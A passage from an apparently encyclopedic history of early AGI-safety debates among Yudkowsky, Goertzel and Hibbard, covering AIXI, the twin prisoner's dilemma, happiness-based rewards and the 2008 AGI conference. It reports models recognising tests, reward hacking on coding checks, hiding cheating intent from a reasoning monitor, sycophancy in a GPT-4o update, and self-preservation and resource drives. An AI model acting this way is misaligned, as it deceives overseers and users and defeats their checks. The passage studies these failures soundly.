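Yudkowsky also claimed that nobody could get an AI's morality right by accident, because human morality contains a long "critical string" of information that is very unlikely to arise by chance. If the string were only 100 bits long, a random guess would be right about once in 10³⁰ tries. But Goertzel was proposing to teach the AI rather than guess, and Yudkowsky allowed that the string could come from existing humans. The selfish AI is a better argument against Goertzel, because it shows how teaching can produce the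 right behaviour without transferring the values behind it. Yudkowsky said the theory behind his larger claim was unpublished and would take a book to explain, so Goertzel had no way to check it.

### AIXI as a test case

Yudkowsky chose AIXI as his example because a formula defines it completely, so nobody could adjust it in the middle of an argument. When he had told Hibbard that reward alone wouldn't make an AI friendly, Hibbard had answered that Yudkowsky was overlooking a learning algorithm that would deal with the problem. Goertzel could likewise say that Novamente would have some feature to prevent any given failure.

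Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI as a reinforcement learning agent for an unknown world. The text first came out as a technical report in January 2003 and later appeared in the book that Legg had named. AIXI assumes only that the world follows some rule that a computer could carry out. The first line below gives each possible future a weight, and the second picks the action:

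ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), over every program *p* with U(*p*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *e*₁…*e*ₘ

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*e*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*e*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ)

Here *k* is the present step and *m* is the last step of the agent's life. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, made up of an observation and a reward *r*. Each program *p* is one possible set of rules for the world, and ℓ(*p*) is its length in bits. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. From the agent's actions, it computes what the agent would perceive if the world followed *p*. The weight ξ (xi) adds up the shares of all the programs that would produce a given series of percepts, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share.

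In the second line, Σ adds up the results for every percept that might come next, and "max" means that the agent will also choose the best action at each later step. "Arg max" picks the action that makes the total largest.

Suppose that only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and that it has one step left. One program is 10 bits long, and in its world the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. The other is 12 bits long, and in its world the left lever gives nothing and the right gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, or 80% against 20%. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left.

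Because no computer can run AIXI, Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, which considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per decision. Each program must come with a proof that it doesn't overestimate the reward it will earn. Hutter claims that AIXI-tl is more intelligent than any other agent that stays within the limits *t* and *l*. AIXI-tl itself needs computing time of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, which is more than 10³⁰ times *t* when *l* is only 100 bits. For this reason, one contributor to the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* found the theory more exciting than useful. Another expected the exponent to be small enough in practice for human-level AGI on silicon chips.

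Yudkowsky proposed a wager to Goertzel. If Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity and that Goertzel hadn't noticed, Goertzel should count this as a "practice loss". He could keep working on Novamente, but he should admit that he wasn't ready to build a superhuman AI yet. Goertzel answered that he hadn't thought hard about AIXI. He was writing his emails at 90 words a minute, and he had a funding meeting in half an hour and then a paper on gene networks to finish. He thought that what he noticed about AIXI in spare moments was little evidence of what his team would notice in a system they understood far better. Yudkowsky replied that being busy doesn't make ignorance less dangerous.

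Goertzel was right that missing a flaw in someone else's formula is weak evidence about a person's skill with their own design. But AIXI can be written in two lines, and Goertzel had no comparable description of Novamente that an outsider could check for dangerous behaviour.

### A copy in the prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky also attacked Hutter's claim that AIXI was the most intelligent agent possible. He said people easily solve some real problems that AIXI couldn't solve even in principle. Goertzel replied, "I don't see this, nor do I believe it". Yudkowsky promised Legg a fair, physically possible example in which reward was the only measure of success.

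Legg guessed that it would be a quiz on mathematical statements like the one Kurt Gödel used to show that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove every truth. Yudkowsky said no, because an AIXI-tl that lost points for wrong answers would learn whatever method the examiner used to mark them. He expected it to do far better than people.

His example was a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs in *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma*, where the agent's reward comes first, the results are:

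| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the copy's choice is independent of the agent's, defecting earns 2 more whatever the copy does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the copy defects. But an exact copy with the same information will make the same choice. Then the only possible results are 3 each and 2 each, and cooperating earns 1 more. If *w* is the probability that the copy's choice will match the agent's for this reason, cooperating is better when

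*w* × 1 > (1 − *w*) × 2

which means when *w* is above two thirds.

Under the principle Yudkowsky called the Golden Law, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of every process that reasons in the same way. Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that game theorists don't generally accept this kind of reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called superrationality. On 20 May 2003 Hal Finney raised a similar objection on the Extropians list, saying that most game theorists call cooperation irrational here even though two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Yudkowsky replied that he disagreed with them about what rationality is. This dispute matters less than it seems for his test of AIXI, because if people cooperate with their copies and AIXI defects against its own, the people earn more reward, whichever choice is rational.

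AIXI has trouble with copies of itself because its actions enter the programs from outside, and nothing in the programs explains why the agent chose them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game without being part of it. AIXI also considers only worlds that a program can describe. Since no program can compute AIXI, none of those worlds contains a second AIXI. AIXI-tl has the same difficulty because it takes far more than *t* steps, so it isn't one of the programs it considers.

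This part of Yudkowsky's objection has held up well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Hutter, describes the same gap. In its account, an agent that treats itself as separate from the world will defect against its twin, while one that predicts its own actions along with everything else can cooperate, because its choice is evidence of what the twin will do. The case matters in practice, the paper adds, because many AI agents may be copies of one underlying model.

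AIXI would not necessarily always lose, because it can predict a copy without recognizing it as one. In AIXI's formula, each percept comes after the action, so one simple program is "the other player does whatever I have just done". Wyeth and Hutter use almost this rule as their example of the simplest possible world, and AIXI gives it some weight from the start. The rule always correctly predicts an exact copy with the same history.

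Suppose AIXI has so far seen only mutual defection, and gives equal weight to this matching rule and to the rule "the other player always defects". In a single round *w* is one half, so AIXI defects. With *N* rounds left, defecting throughout earns 2*N*. If AIXI cooperates once to see what happens, it earns 3*N* under the matching rule and 2(*N* − 1) under the other, for an average of 2.5*N* − 1, which is higher than 2*N* whenever more than two rounds remain. The copy makes the same calculation, so both try cooperating in the same round and find that it earns more. A full AIXI weighs countless other rules, so the example doesn't prove that it would keep cooperating. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a repeated game with a small set of strategies in which two ideal agents either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

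The comparison with people also has a weakness. Hutter's claim is about different agents facing the same world, but in Yudkowsky's test each contestant plays a copy of itself, so the human and AIXI-tl face different opponents. If AIXI-tl played the human's copy and correctly predicted that it would cooperate, AIXI-tl would defect and earn 5, where the human earned 3. So the test doesn't refute Hutter's claim as he defined it, though it identifies a situation that the definition leaves out.

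Hutter apparently thought that the problem would matter little in practice. According to a commenter in *the problem with aixi*, a LessWrong discussion, he expected an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through a camera, as people see their hands when they write. Fixing the formula itself has been harder. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct fix, in which AIXI predicts its own actions by the same method as its percepts. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this version never fully learns even a rule as simple as each percept repeating the last action, but they don't know whether it would ever choose such a sequence. They think more highly of a version by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), which can consider worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. Yudkowsky also returned to the prisoner's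 dilemma as a co-author of *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014).

Yudkowsky had told Legg that the example had nothing to do with Friendliness. He used it to argue for his own expertise. If he could find a flaw in AIXI that others had missed, he said, Goertzel had some reason to trust conclusions that Yudkowsky couldn't explain in an email. The flaw was real, and finding it is some evidence that he understood ideal agents well. But it is much weaker evidence about how an AI would turn out after years of teaching, the question he and Goertzel disagreed about.

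### Models that suspect a test

Tests are less informative if a system can recognise them, and AI models can now sometimes do this. Yudkowsky's selfish AI behaves well because it is still weak. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

Suppose an older model broke the rules in one test out of three and a new model breaks them in one out of twenty, but the new model also writes more often that someone is probably testing it. Part of the improvement may come from recognising the test. The improvement may also be entirely real, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

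Goertzel's approach gets some support from how researchers discovered that models can recognise tests. They built the models, tested them, and noticed behaviour that no one could have predicted in detail from the theories of 2003. They have also caught models cheating on coding tasks by making the automatic checks pass without solving the problem, which is the sort of visible mistake people can learn from. But none of these systems was too capable to correct, so the findings don't test what Yudkowsky feared most.

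They do show that a failure can go unnoticed on a smaller scale. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model on coding tasks while a second model checked its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide that intention and went on cheating. A developer who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the training was working.

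## Bill Hibbard's proposal to train AI on human happiness, and the dispute over it, 2001–2008

Goertzel expected to learn by experiment what an AI should value, whereas Hibbard already proposed rewarding it when people are happy. Between 2003 and 2008, Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued over whether that reward would make a machine safe and who would choose the rewards of the most powerful machines.

### Happiness as a reward

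In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that rules would not keep a superhuman machine safe. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots bound by a law against injuring people. Hibbard thought any such law would be ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to shape the machine's motives instead.

Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. This is supervised learning, in which people label examples and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. The engineers would then hard-wire the finished recogniser into a far more capable learner as the source of its reward, which would be positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. Hibbard also wanted the learner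 to predict future happiness and count the predictions as reward. Otherwise it might never vaccinate a child, because the injection would make the child cry before it brought any benefit.

Hibbard saw immediately that a machine that maximises average happiness could raise the average by killing unhappy people. Four people who score 9, 8, 7 and 0 have an average of 6, and without the last of them the average is 8. He took a mother's love as his model, because a mother values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. By 2006 he had a more exact remedy, to give anyone who has died the lowest possible score. In this example, that keeps the average at 6. He also ruled out giving the machine any interests of its own, because people wouldn't understand its thinking well enough to tell how it was resolving conflicts between its interests and theirs.

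### The tiny smiling figures

Yudkowsky objected that things other than happy people might satisfy the recogniser. In May 2003 he wrote on SL4 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy it. Three years later he circulated a draft chapter for Bostrom's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which he quoted Hibbard's 2001 article and asked whether such an AI would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

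A recogniser can classify every training case correctly and still make this mistake. Suppose it scores only two features, giving 1 or 0 for whether a mouth turns up at the corners and 1 or 0 for whether a living person is present. It multiplies each score by a weight and reports happiness if the total is above 0.7. A mouth-heavy recogniser gives the mouth a weight of 0.8 and the person 0.4, while a balanced one gives each 0.6.

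| Case | Upturned mouth | Living person | Mouth-heavy total | Balanced total | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person (training) | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Happy |
| Frowning person (training) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Not happy |
| Boat (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not happy |
| Tiny smiling figure (new) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Not happy |

Both recognisers get all the training cases right, so the engineers have no reason to prefer the balanced one. But the mouth-heavy recogniser classifies the figure as happy. Suppose the learner gains 1 point for each report of happiness and loses 1 for each unhappy person, and the material needed to support one person would make a million figures. The learner then scores highest by making figures. If six billion people frowned at the result, it could make up the loss by turning the material needed to support 6,000 of them into figures. Until the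 learner can build the figures, though, the recogniser seems to work, which is the kind of silent failure Yudkowsky had warned Goertzel about.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why a larger set of examples wouldn't settle the matter by itself. A 256-by-256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Each labelled picture rules out only half of the remaining ways. Even after a billion labels, almost every possible picture would be unlabelled, and how a program sorts those depends on the kinds of rule it tends to learn.

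Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. In his version, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

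He admitted that he had never found an original source, and the story may not be true. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin later said that it came from him, in an email reproduced in the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had heard a talk on training a network to detect tanks, and had remarked from the audience that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, the reverse of the weather in the story. The story may therefore have started with a listener's suggestion rather than a failed army test. The example in the table makes the same point without relying on this story.

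### Would a superintelligence be fooled?

Hibbard replied on 5 June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they made the AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

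Yudkowsky answered that the AI "*is* the code", so it doesn't look its code over and hand it back if it is wrong. In the example above, the learner may know that the figures aren't people. But the mouth-heavy recogniser produces its reward, and still gives each figure a total of 0.8. The learner would lose nearly all its reward if it switched to the balanced recogniser, so it has no reason to switch. On 12 June Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as wanted or unwanted. A program can tell things apart by comparing them, but to classify them this way it also needs information about what somebody wants.

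This is a good answer to the 2001 proposal, in which the engineers finish the recogniser before the AI becomes very intelligent. But Hibbard had already changed that part in a 2004 paper, where the recogniser kept learning, with people's agreement as its reward, while other processes learned how to make people happy. If people label one tiny figure "not happy", the recogniser that relies heavily on mouths has to change its weights. However, the 2004 design takes agreement from whatever the system currently recognises as human, so a faulty recogniser might accept agreement from something that isn't human. Yudkowsky's example was tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

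Hibbard's best reply came on 15 June. He pointed out that people constantly rely on one another to classify things in the same way, and that they agree almost unanimously about what a human is. A sufficiently intelligent AI that is rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do, and so won't count a smiley face as a person. This is a good reason to expect the AI to classify accurately, but a weaker reason to expect it to behave well, because it could also get agreement, or happiness, by changing the people.

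Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 subscriber, had raised a similar problem a week earlier, predicting that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't call that long-term satisfaction with life, which they associate with love, meaningful work and good conversation, and that the AI would share their judgement. He later conceded something close to Powell's point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, written in 2012 or later, where he acknowledged that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, and called it moot now that he had admitted the true error.

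Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *Magical Categories*. Even if the recogniser classified human smiles perfectly, he argued, a superintelligence could fix people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. In the comments, a reader identified by another commenter as Shane Legg agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but thought that intelligence requires reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused them with happy people.

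### Who would choose the goals

Hibbard's first public criticism of the Singularity Institute had been mainly political. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that the largest AIs would pursue profit for companies or political and military power for governments, whatever their researchers wanted. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

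Hibbard didn't think well-meaning inventors could prevent this, because wealthy organisations would buy their work or governments would seize it. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he gave the example of George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the US government took over the work and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could bring about laws to protect everyone's interests and an agency to enforce them.

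Yudkowsky replied on 10 May 2003 that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem is "people doing it by accident". He argued that giving an AI selfish values takes the same knowledge as giving it fair ones, and that without this knowledge either attempt would fail. People fighting over an AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and rejected them all. Hibbard responded to the list the next day.

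| Assumption that Yudkowsky rejected | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones. |
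| There is no self-improving seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. | He had not said this, and his book discussed how AIs would evolve. |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is easy. | He never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | They already regulate nuclear power. Regulating AI won't be simple, but AI will be unsafe without it. |
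| Officials can understand the choices that divide builders from the public, and those conflicts matter more than the builders' competence. | AIs built for profit may enrich their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people. |

Goertzel thought the disagreement depended mostly on takeoff speed. Hibbard agreed that speed mattered, and expected a soft takeoff, with years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. That would give the public time to become alarmed and politicians time to act.

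On 26 May Hibbard described three policies governments could adopt. They could prohibit AI, as Bill Joy had suggested, but Hibbard thought voters would want the wealth it created and that in the long run nobody could stop outlaws from building it. They could allow it without regulation, which he took to be the policy of the Institute and most SL4 members, but he put the probability of unsafe AI in that case close to 1. Or they could allow and regulate it, which he called the best of "a set of bad alternatives".

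He also answered several objections to regulation. He said designers should have to convince officials that a design was safe, since officials might not understand it themselves. Projects that refused to cooperate would have to hide their computers and staff, which he thought would slow them down. He called countries without regulation a disturbing problem, and could only hope that democracies would be more numerous and more cooperative by then.

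Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one helpful regulation that a government could enforce. Hibbard produced a draft on 29 May. It required any machine that could learn and perform at least 10¹⁵ operations a second to start with human happiness as its only source of reward, using a recogniser trained by experts in human behaviour. The threshold was 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he gave as an example. Powerful chips would detect when they were part of a large cluster and stop working unless they had an inspection certificate. Treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop such machines, while a looser one would license outside projects and put inspectors on their design teams.

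Yudkowsky first raised the tiny mannequins in reply to this draft law, which would have required every powerful AI to have a goal he considered fatal. He wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that Hibbard had just given an example of how democracy could get everyone killed. This was a serious criticism of the draft, since Hibbard himself later gave up the fixed recogniser. But it doesn't rule out regulations that don't depend on knowing the right goal, such as limits on large clusters of chips.

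Yudkowsky also had no clear way to make others use a safe design if he found one. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained on 10 May that a forthcoming conference had no speaker in favour of regulation. Later that day, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked how anyone but a government could enforce its design.

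### Training on human approval

Developers now train AI models by a method that resembles Hibbard's two steps. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and a common formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

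If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts people will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then use the scores as rewards for the main model. Unlike Hibbard's recogniser, a reward model usually scores answers rather than people's long-term happiness. Developers also often penalise the main model for answering very differently from how it did before this training, which discourages answers very unlike those people have judged.

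In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had probably weakened another reward that limited flattery. The results of its routine tests had looked good, and users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. A thumbs-up, like a smile, is evidence that someone is pleased, but a model can get one without benefiting them.

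Models also game scores that don't come from people. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, asked to speed up a program, had instead found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned it. When asked about this kind of cheating, the model could answer that it wasn't what the user wanted. This supports Yudkowsky's main reply to Hibbard, that understanding what people mean doesn't correct a system whose reward comes from something else.

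Hibbard's argument from human consensus has also held up fairly well. Current models can easily tell a smiley face from a person, and they usually classify everyday things as people do, because they have learned from huge amounts of human writing and pictures. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that solving the problem would require more than learning from examples that people had labelled. Models have learned ordinary categories from human data better than one would expect from his argument. Their success doesn't show whether those categories would still be adequate in a system able to rearrange the world.

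Hibbard was largely right about who would own advanced AI. In 2005 he named Google and Microsoft among the well-funded groups likely to outpace the Institute, and large companies now build the strongest models and choose what to reward. Yudkowsky thought it extremely implausible that people with such narrow aims would understand enough to build more than a "thermostat AI". But in the same message he warned that people with enough computing power might produce AI by brute force, without understanding it. Modern training is fairly close to that, since developers can build a capable model but can't explain most of what it has learned.

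Hibbard's computing threshold is now far too low for its original purpose. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in AI training. Regulators later adopted the general idea of a computing threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold measures total computation rather than speed, which Hibbard used.

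Accidents and conflicts of interest are also harder to separate than the 2003 argument suggested. OpenAI made its model flattering by accident, but a company that makes money when people enjoy its product has a reason to reward the model for winning their approval. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about unintended harm, and combined that danger with his own worry about powerful companies. In one of the book's examples, a chief executive can't understand an AI's model of society, gives up directing the AI in detail, and tells it to maximise profits. The AI then commits any harmful act that raises profits, if it can avoid the legal consequences.

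## The first AGI conference, Memphis 2008, and the series that followed

Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Hibbard argued mostly by email. AGI researchers also began meeting in person in 2006, and they held their first full conference, in Memphis, in March 2008. In a workshop after the technical talks, several of them discussed whether their work might be dangerous.

### From Bethesda to Memphis

About 40 researchers came to the first meeting, a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. The proceedings, as listed in dblp's *AGI 2006*, include a collection of definitions of intelligence by Legg and Hutter and a comparison of four AGI designs by Goertzel, Wang, Stan Franklin and Alexei Samsonovich. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, recalls that the participants did not agree on what AGI was or how to build it, but did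 agree that researchers should study intelligence as a whole. Most mainstream AI researchers did not accept this, so the AGI researchers organised their own conferences.

In their introduction to the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered eight common objections to AGI research. One was that AGI is dangerous. The other seven were doubts about whether it was possible, new or worth working on, such as the complaint that it was just hype. AGI researchers were evidently more used to answering skeptics than people who worried about the dangers of AGI.

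In April 2007, Goertzel (2007), in *Announcement*, invited SL4's readers to the Memphis conference, hoping for "an historic occasion" that would help make AGI a coherent field of research. Anyone could attend. The organisers particularly wanted papers on projects with a theory of intelligence as a whole, an engineering plan for implementing it on a computer, and some concrete results. Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, chaired the conference. Goertzel and Wang chaired the programme committee, whose members included Hutter and researchers from IBM, Los Alamos National Laboratory and several universities. Bruce Klein, who worked at Novamente and had been the driving force behind the Bethesda workshop, sent out a later call for papers in September (Klein 2007, *CFP*). By then the conference also had the cooperation of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial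 Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers.

The organisers received 66 submissions and accepted 49, which dblp's *AGI 2008* lists as 32 full-length papers, nine short position statements and eight workshop papers. According to AGI-08's website (2008), more than 130 people attended the conference on 1–3 March and more than 60 attended the workshop.

### What the builders presented

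Many of the technical papers described cognitive architectures, which are frameworks of memories and processes meant to stay the same whatever task the system is doing. John Laird presented new work on Soar, one of the oldest. Soar traditionally ran on if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to leave the room and the door is closed, consider opening the door". Laird was adding long-term memories, new ways of learning and non-symbolic representations. De Garis, who led the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, planned an artificial brain made of many small neural networks, each produced by simulated evolution and then connected to the others.

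Other researchers worked on reasoning. Matthew Iklé and Goertzel presented a logic in which each statement carries four numbers instead of a single probability. The values 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 10, for example, mean there is a 90% chance that the system's estimate will lie between 0.6 and 0.8 after ten more observations. A system that has heard 7 dogs out of 10 bark and one that has heard 700 out of 1,000 would both estimate that 70% of dogs bark, but the second would give a narrower range because it has more evidence.

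Some of the demonstrations took place in Second Life, an online virtual world. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008) introduced Eddie, a simulated four-year-old that its researchers had just shown at an AI conference, almost certainly the one in Memphis. Their video was about false belief. Psychologists test children's understanding of false belief with a short story in which Anna puts a toy in a box and leaves the room, and Ben then moves it to a cupboard. A child who understands that Anna doesn't know about the move will say she will look in the box. A program can deduce the same answer from two rules, that people believe what they see and that they go on believing it until they learn otherwise. The program needs no training examples, but a programmer has to supply the rules, and everyday life would require an enormous number of them.

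Goertzel's company, Novamente, had a virtual pet that learned from its owner. *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008), the Kurzweil Library's summary of *New Scientist*'s coverage, reported that the company would release it in virtual worlds later that year. In 2002 Goertzel had wanted to teach an AI its values through experience, but his system had no suitable senses. A virtual world could provide simple ones without the cost of a robot. But teaching a pet to fetch reveals little about how a system would treat people once it no longer depended on them.

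Only five of the thirty or so technical talks on the AGI-08 programme were in the session on learning. They included a computable approximation to Hutter's AIXI and a paper by Matthew Taylor, Gregory Kuhlmann and Peter Stone on transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned in one task to learn another. Mainstream machine learning researchers would have recognised these subjects. Brian Milch argued that a system with human-level abilities would need a huge amount of knowledge, and that the most practical way to provide it was to have the system learn from the text, images and video already online. Milch wanted to use an explicit probability model rather than the large neural networks that developers later used, but his plan to train on online material is much closer to their approach than the rule-based designs are.

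The designs presented in Memphis were much harder to compare than mainstream machine learning programs, which had error rates on shared tests. Someone who claims that an architecture will be generally intelligent once all its parts work together can blame poor results on the missing parts. This also made safety harder to argue about, because nobody could say which design was closest to working or what it would do if it worked.

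### The workshop on ethics and the future

The organisers explained that futurist conferences had been discussing the implications of AGI without always understanding the technical details. They wanted a discussion based on the research presented in Memphis. Many of the speakers listed on the AGI-08 workshop page, including de Garis, Goertzel and Hibbard, had also given technical talks. Yudkowsky was not listed.

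De Garis had been writing about "artilects", or artificial intellects, since *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), an article in the AAAI's magazine. In Memphis, he argued in *The Artilect War* that the question of whether to build these godlike machines, with abilities trillions of trillions of times greater than a human's, would dominate world politics later this century. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to stop this, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. He expected a war between the Cosmists and the Terrans to kill billions of people.

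De Garis gives the reasoning in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*. The Terrans think artilects might one day exterminate humanity as a pest, and could do it easily. If the Cosmists refuse to stop, the Terrans will try to kill them to save the species. The Cosmists will see this coming and arm themselves. He points out that about 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century, over smaller questions than the survival of humanity.

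This danger arises once each side believes that artilects are possible and that the other side won't back down, even if no artilect is hostile or is ever built. But the argument leaves out most of what governments do before they go to war, such as negotiating limits, inspecting one another's laboratories or buying time. It also requires the Terrans to accept certain mass killing now to prevent a possible extermination later. De Garis's fears evidently did not persuade him to stop trying to build an artificial brain himself.

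Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that advanced AIs of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their builders took care to prevent it. Hibbard returned to his worry about who would own such machines. In *Open Source AI* he argued that superhuman machines would require changes in law and economics, and that publishing their designs would help by discouraging corruption, letting many people look for errors and encouraging political cooperation.

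J. Storrs Hall, who had just published a book on giving machines a conscience, expected machines to become more intelligent and more numerous than people. In *Engineering Utopia* he asked whether people would get to choose the moral character of these machines, or whether evolution and runaway self-improvement would determine it. A machine with a conscience could still be a threat if competition rewarded machines that ignored theirs.

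Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj treated ethics as something an AGI would develop in stages. They drew on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that children first obey to avoid punishment, later follow the rules of their society and may eventually reason from principles of their own. Goertzel and Bugaj combined this with work on empathy and linked the stages to a system's growing ability to reason. The theory might help teachers decide what an AGI is ready to learn, but it does not resolve Yudkowsky's 2003 objection, because a selfish system could learn to give the answers its teachers expect at each stage.

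Scott Livingston, Jamie Garvey and Itamar Elhanany discussed the implications of an AGI based on reinforcement learning. Samsonovich and three colleagues took up the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processes produce experience at all. Natasha Vita-More, a designer and transhumanist, spoke about designing possible futures. The workshop covered every aspect of AGI except engineering, so the possibility that AGI might end humanity was one of many subjects discussed in a short time.

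AGI researchers still do not seem to have dismissed the danger, since the workshop drew nearly half as many people as the conference and its papers appeared in the same volume as the technical ones. Academic conferences often use workshops for subjects outside the main call for papers, but the arrangement suggests that the organisers saw the danger as a consequence of AGI to discuss after the technical talks, not as a problem that a design had to solve. In the call for papers, they asked for a theory, a plan and results, but not for an explanation of how a project would keep its system safe. A researcher who attended only the technical sessions would not have heard de Garis or Omohundro discuss the danger.

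One talk in the main programme was about ethics. The roboticist Ronald Arkin described how to build ethical limits on the use of force into the control system of a robot that can kill. He could specify these limits partly because the laws of war already provide rules about whom a soldier may attack, but no comparable rules existed for a machine far more capable than its makers.

Wang still describes AGI researchers' attitude in much the same terms. He writes that most of them think the evidence so far suggests AGI will benefit people rather than destroy them. He accepts that crucial safety problems remain open, but thinks solving them requires faster AGI research. That follows if the missing knowledge comes mainly from working systems, but if it comes mainly from theory, as Yudkowsky believed, building faster leaves less time to find it.

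### OpenCog and the Singularity Institute

David Hart and Goertzel introduced OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of Novamente's code, in their workshop talk. OpenCog was meant to let several methods, including logical reasoning and learning, work on the same store of knowledge. For example, if one method learned that a certain box usually contains food, another could use that fact when planning where to go. Anyone could add a method or test someone else's.

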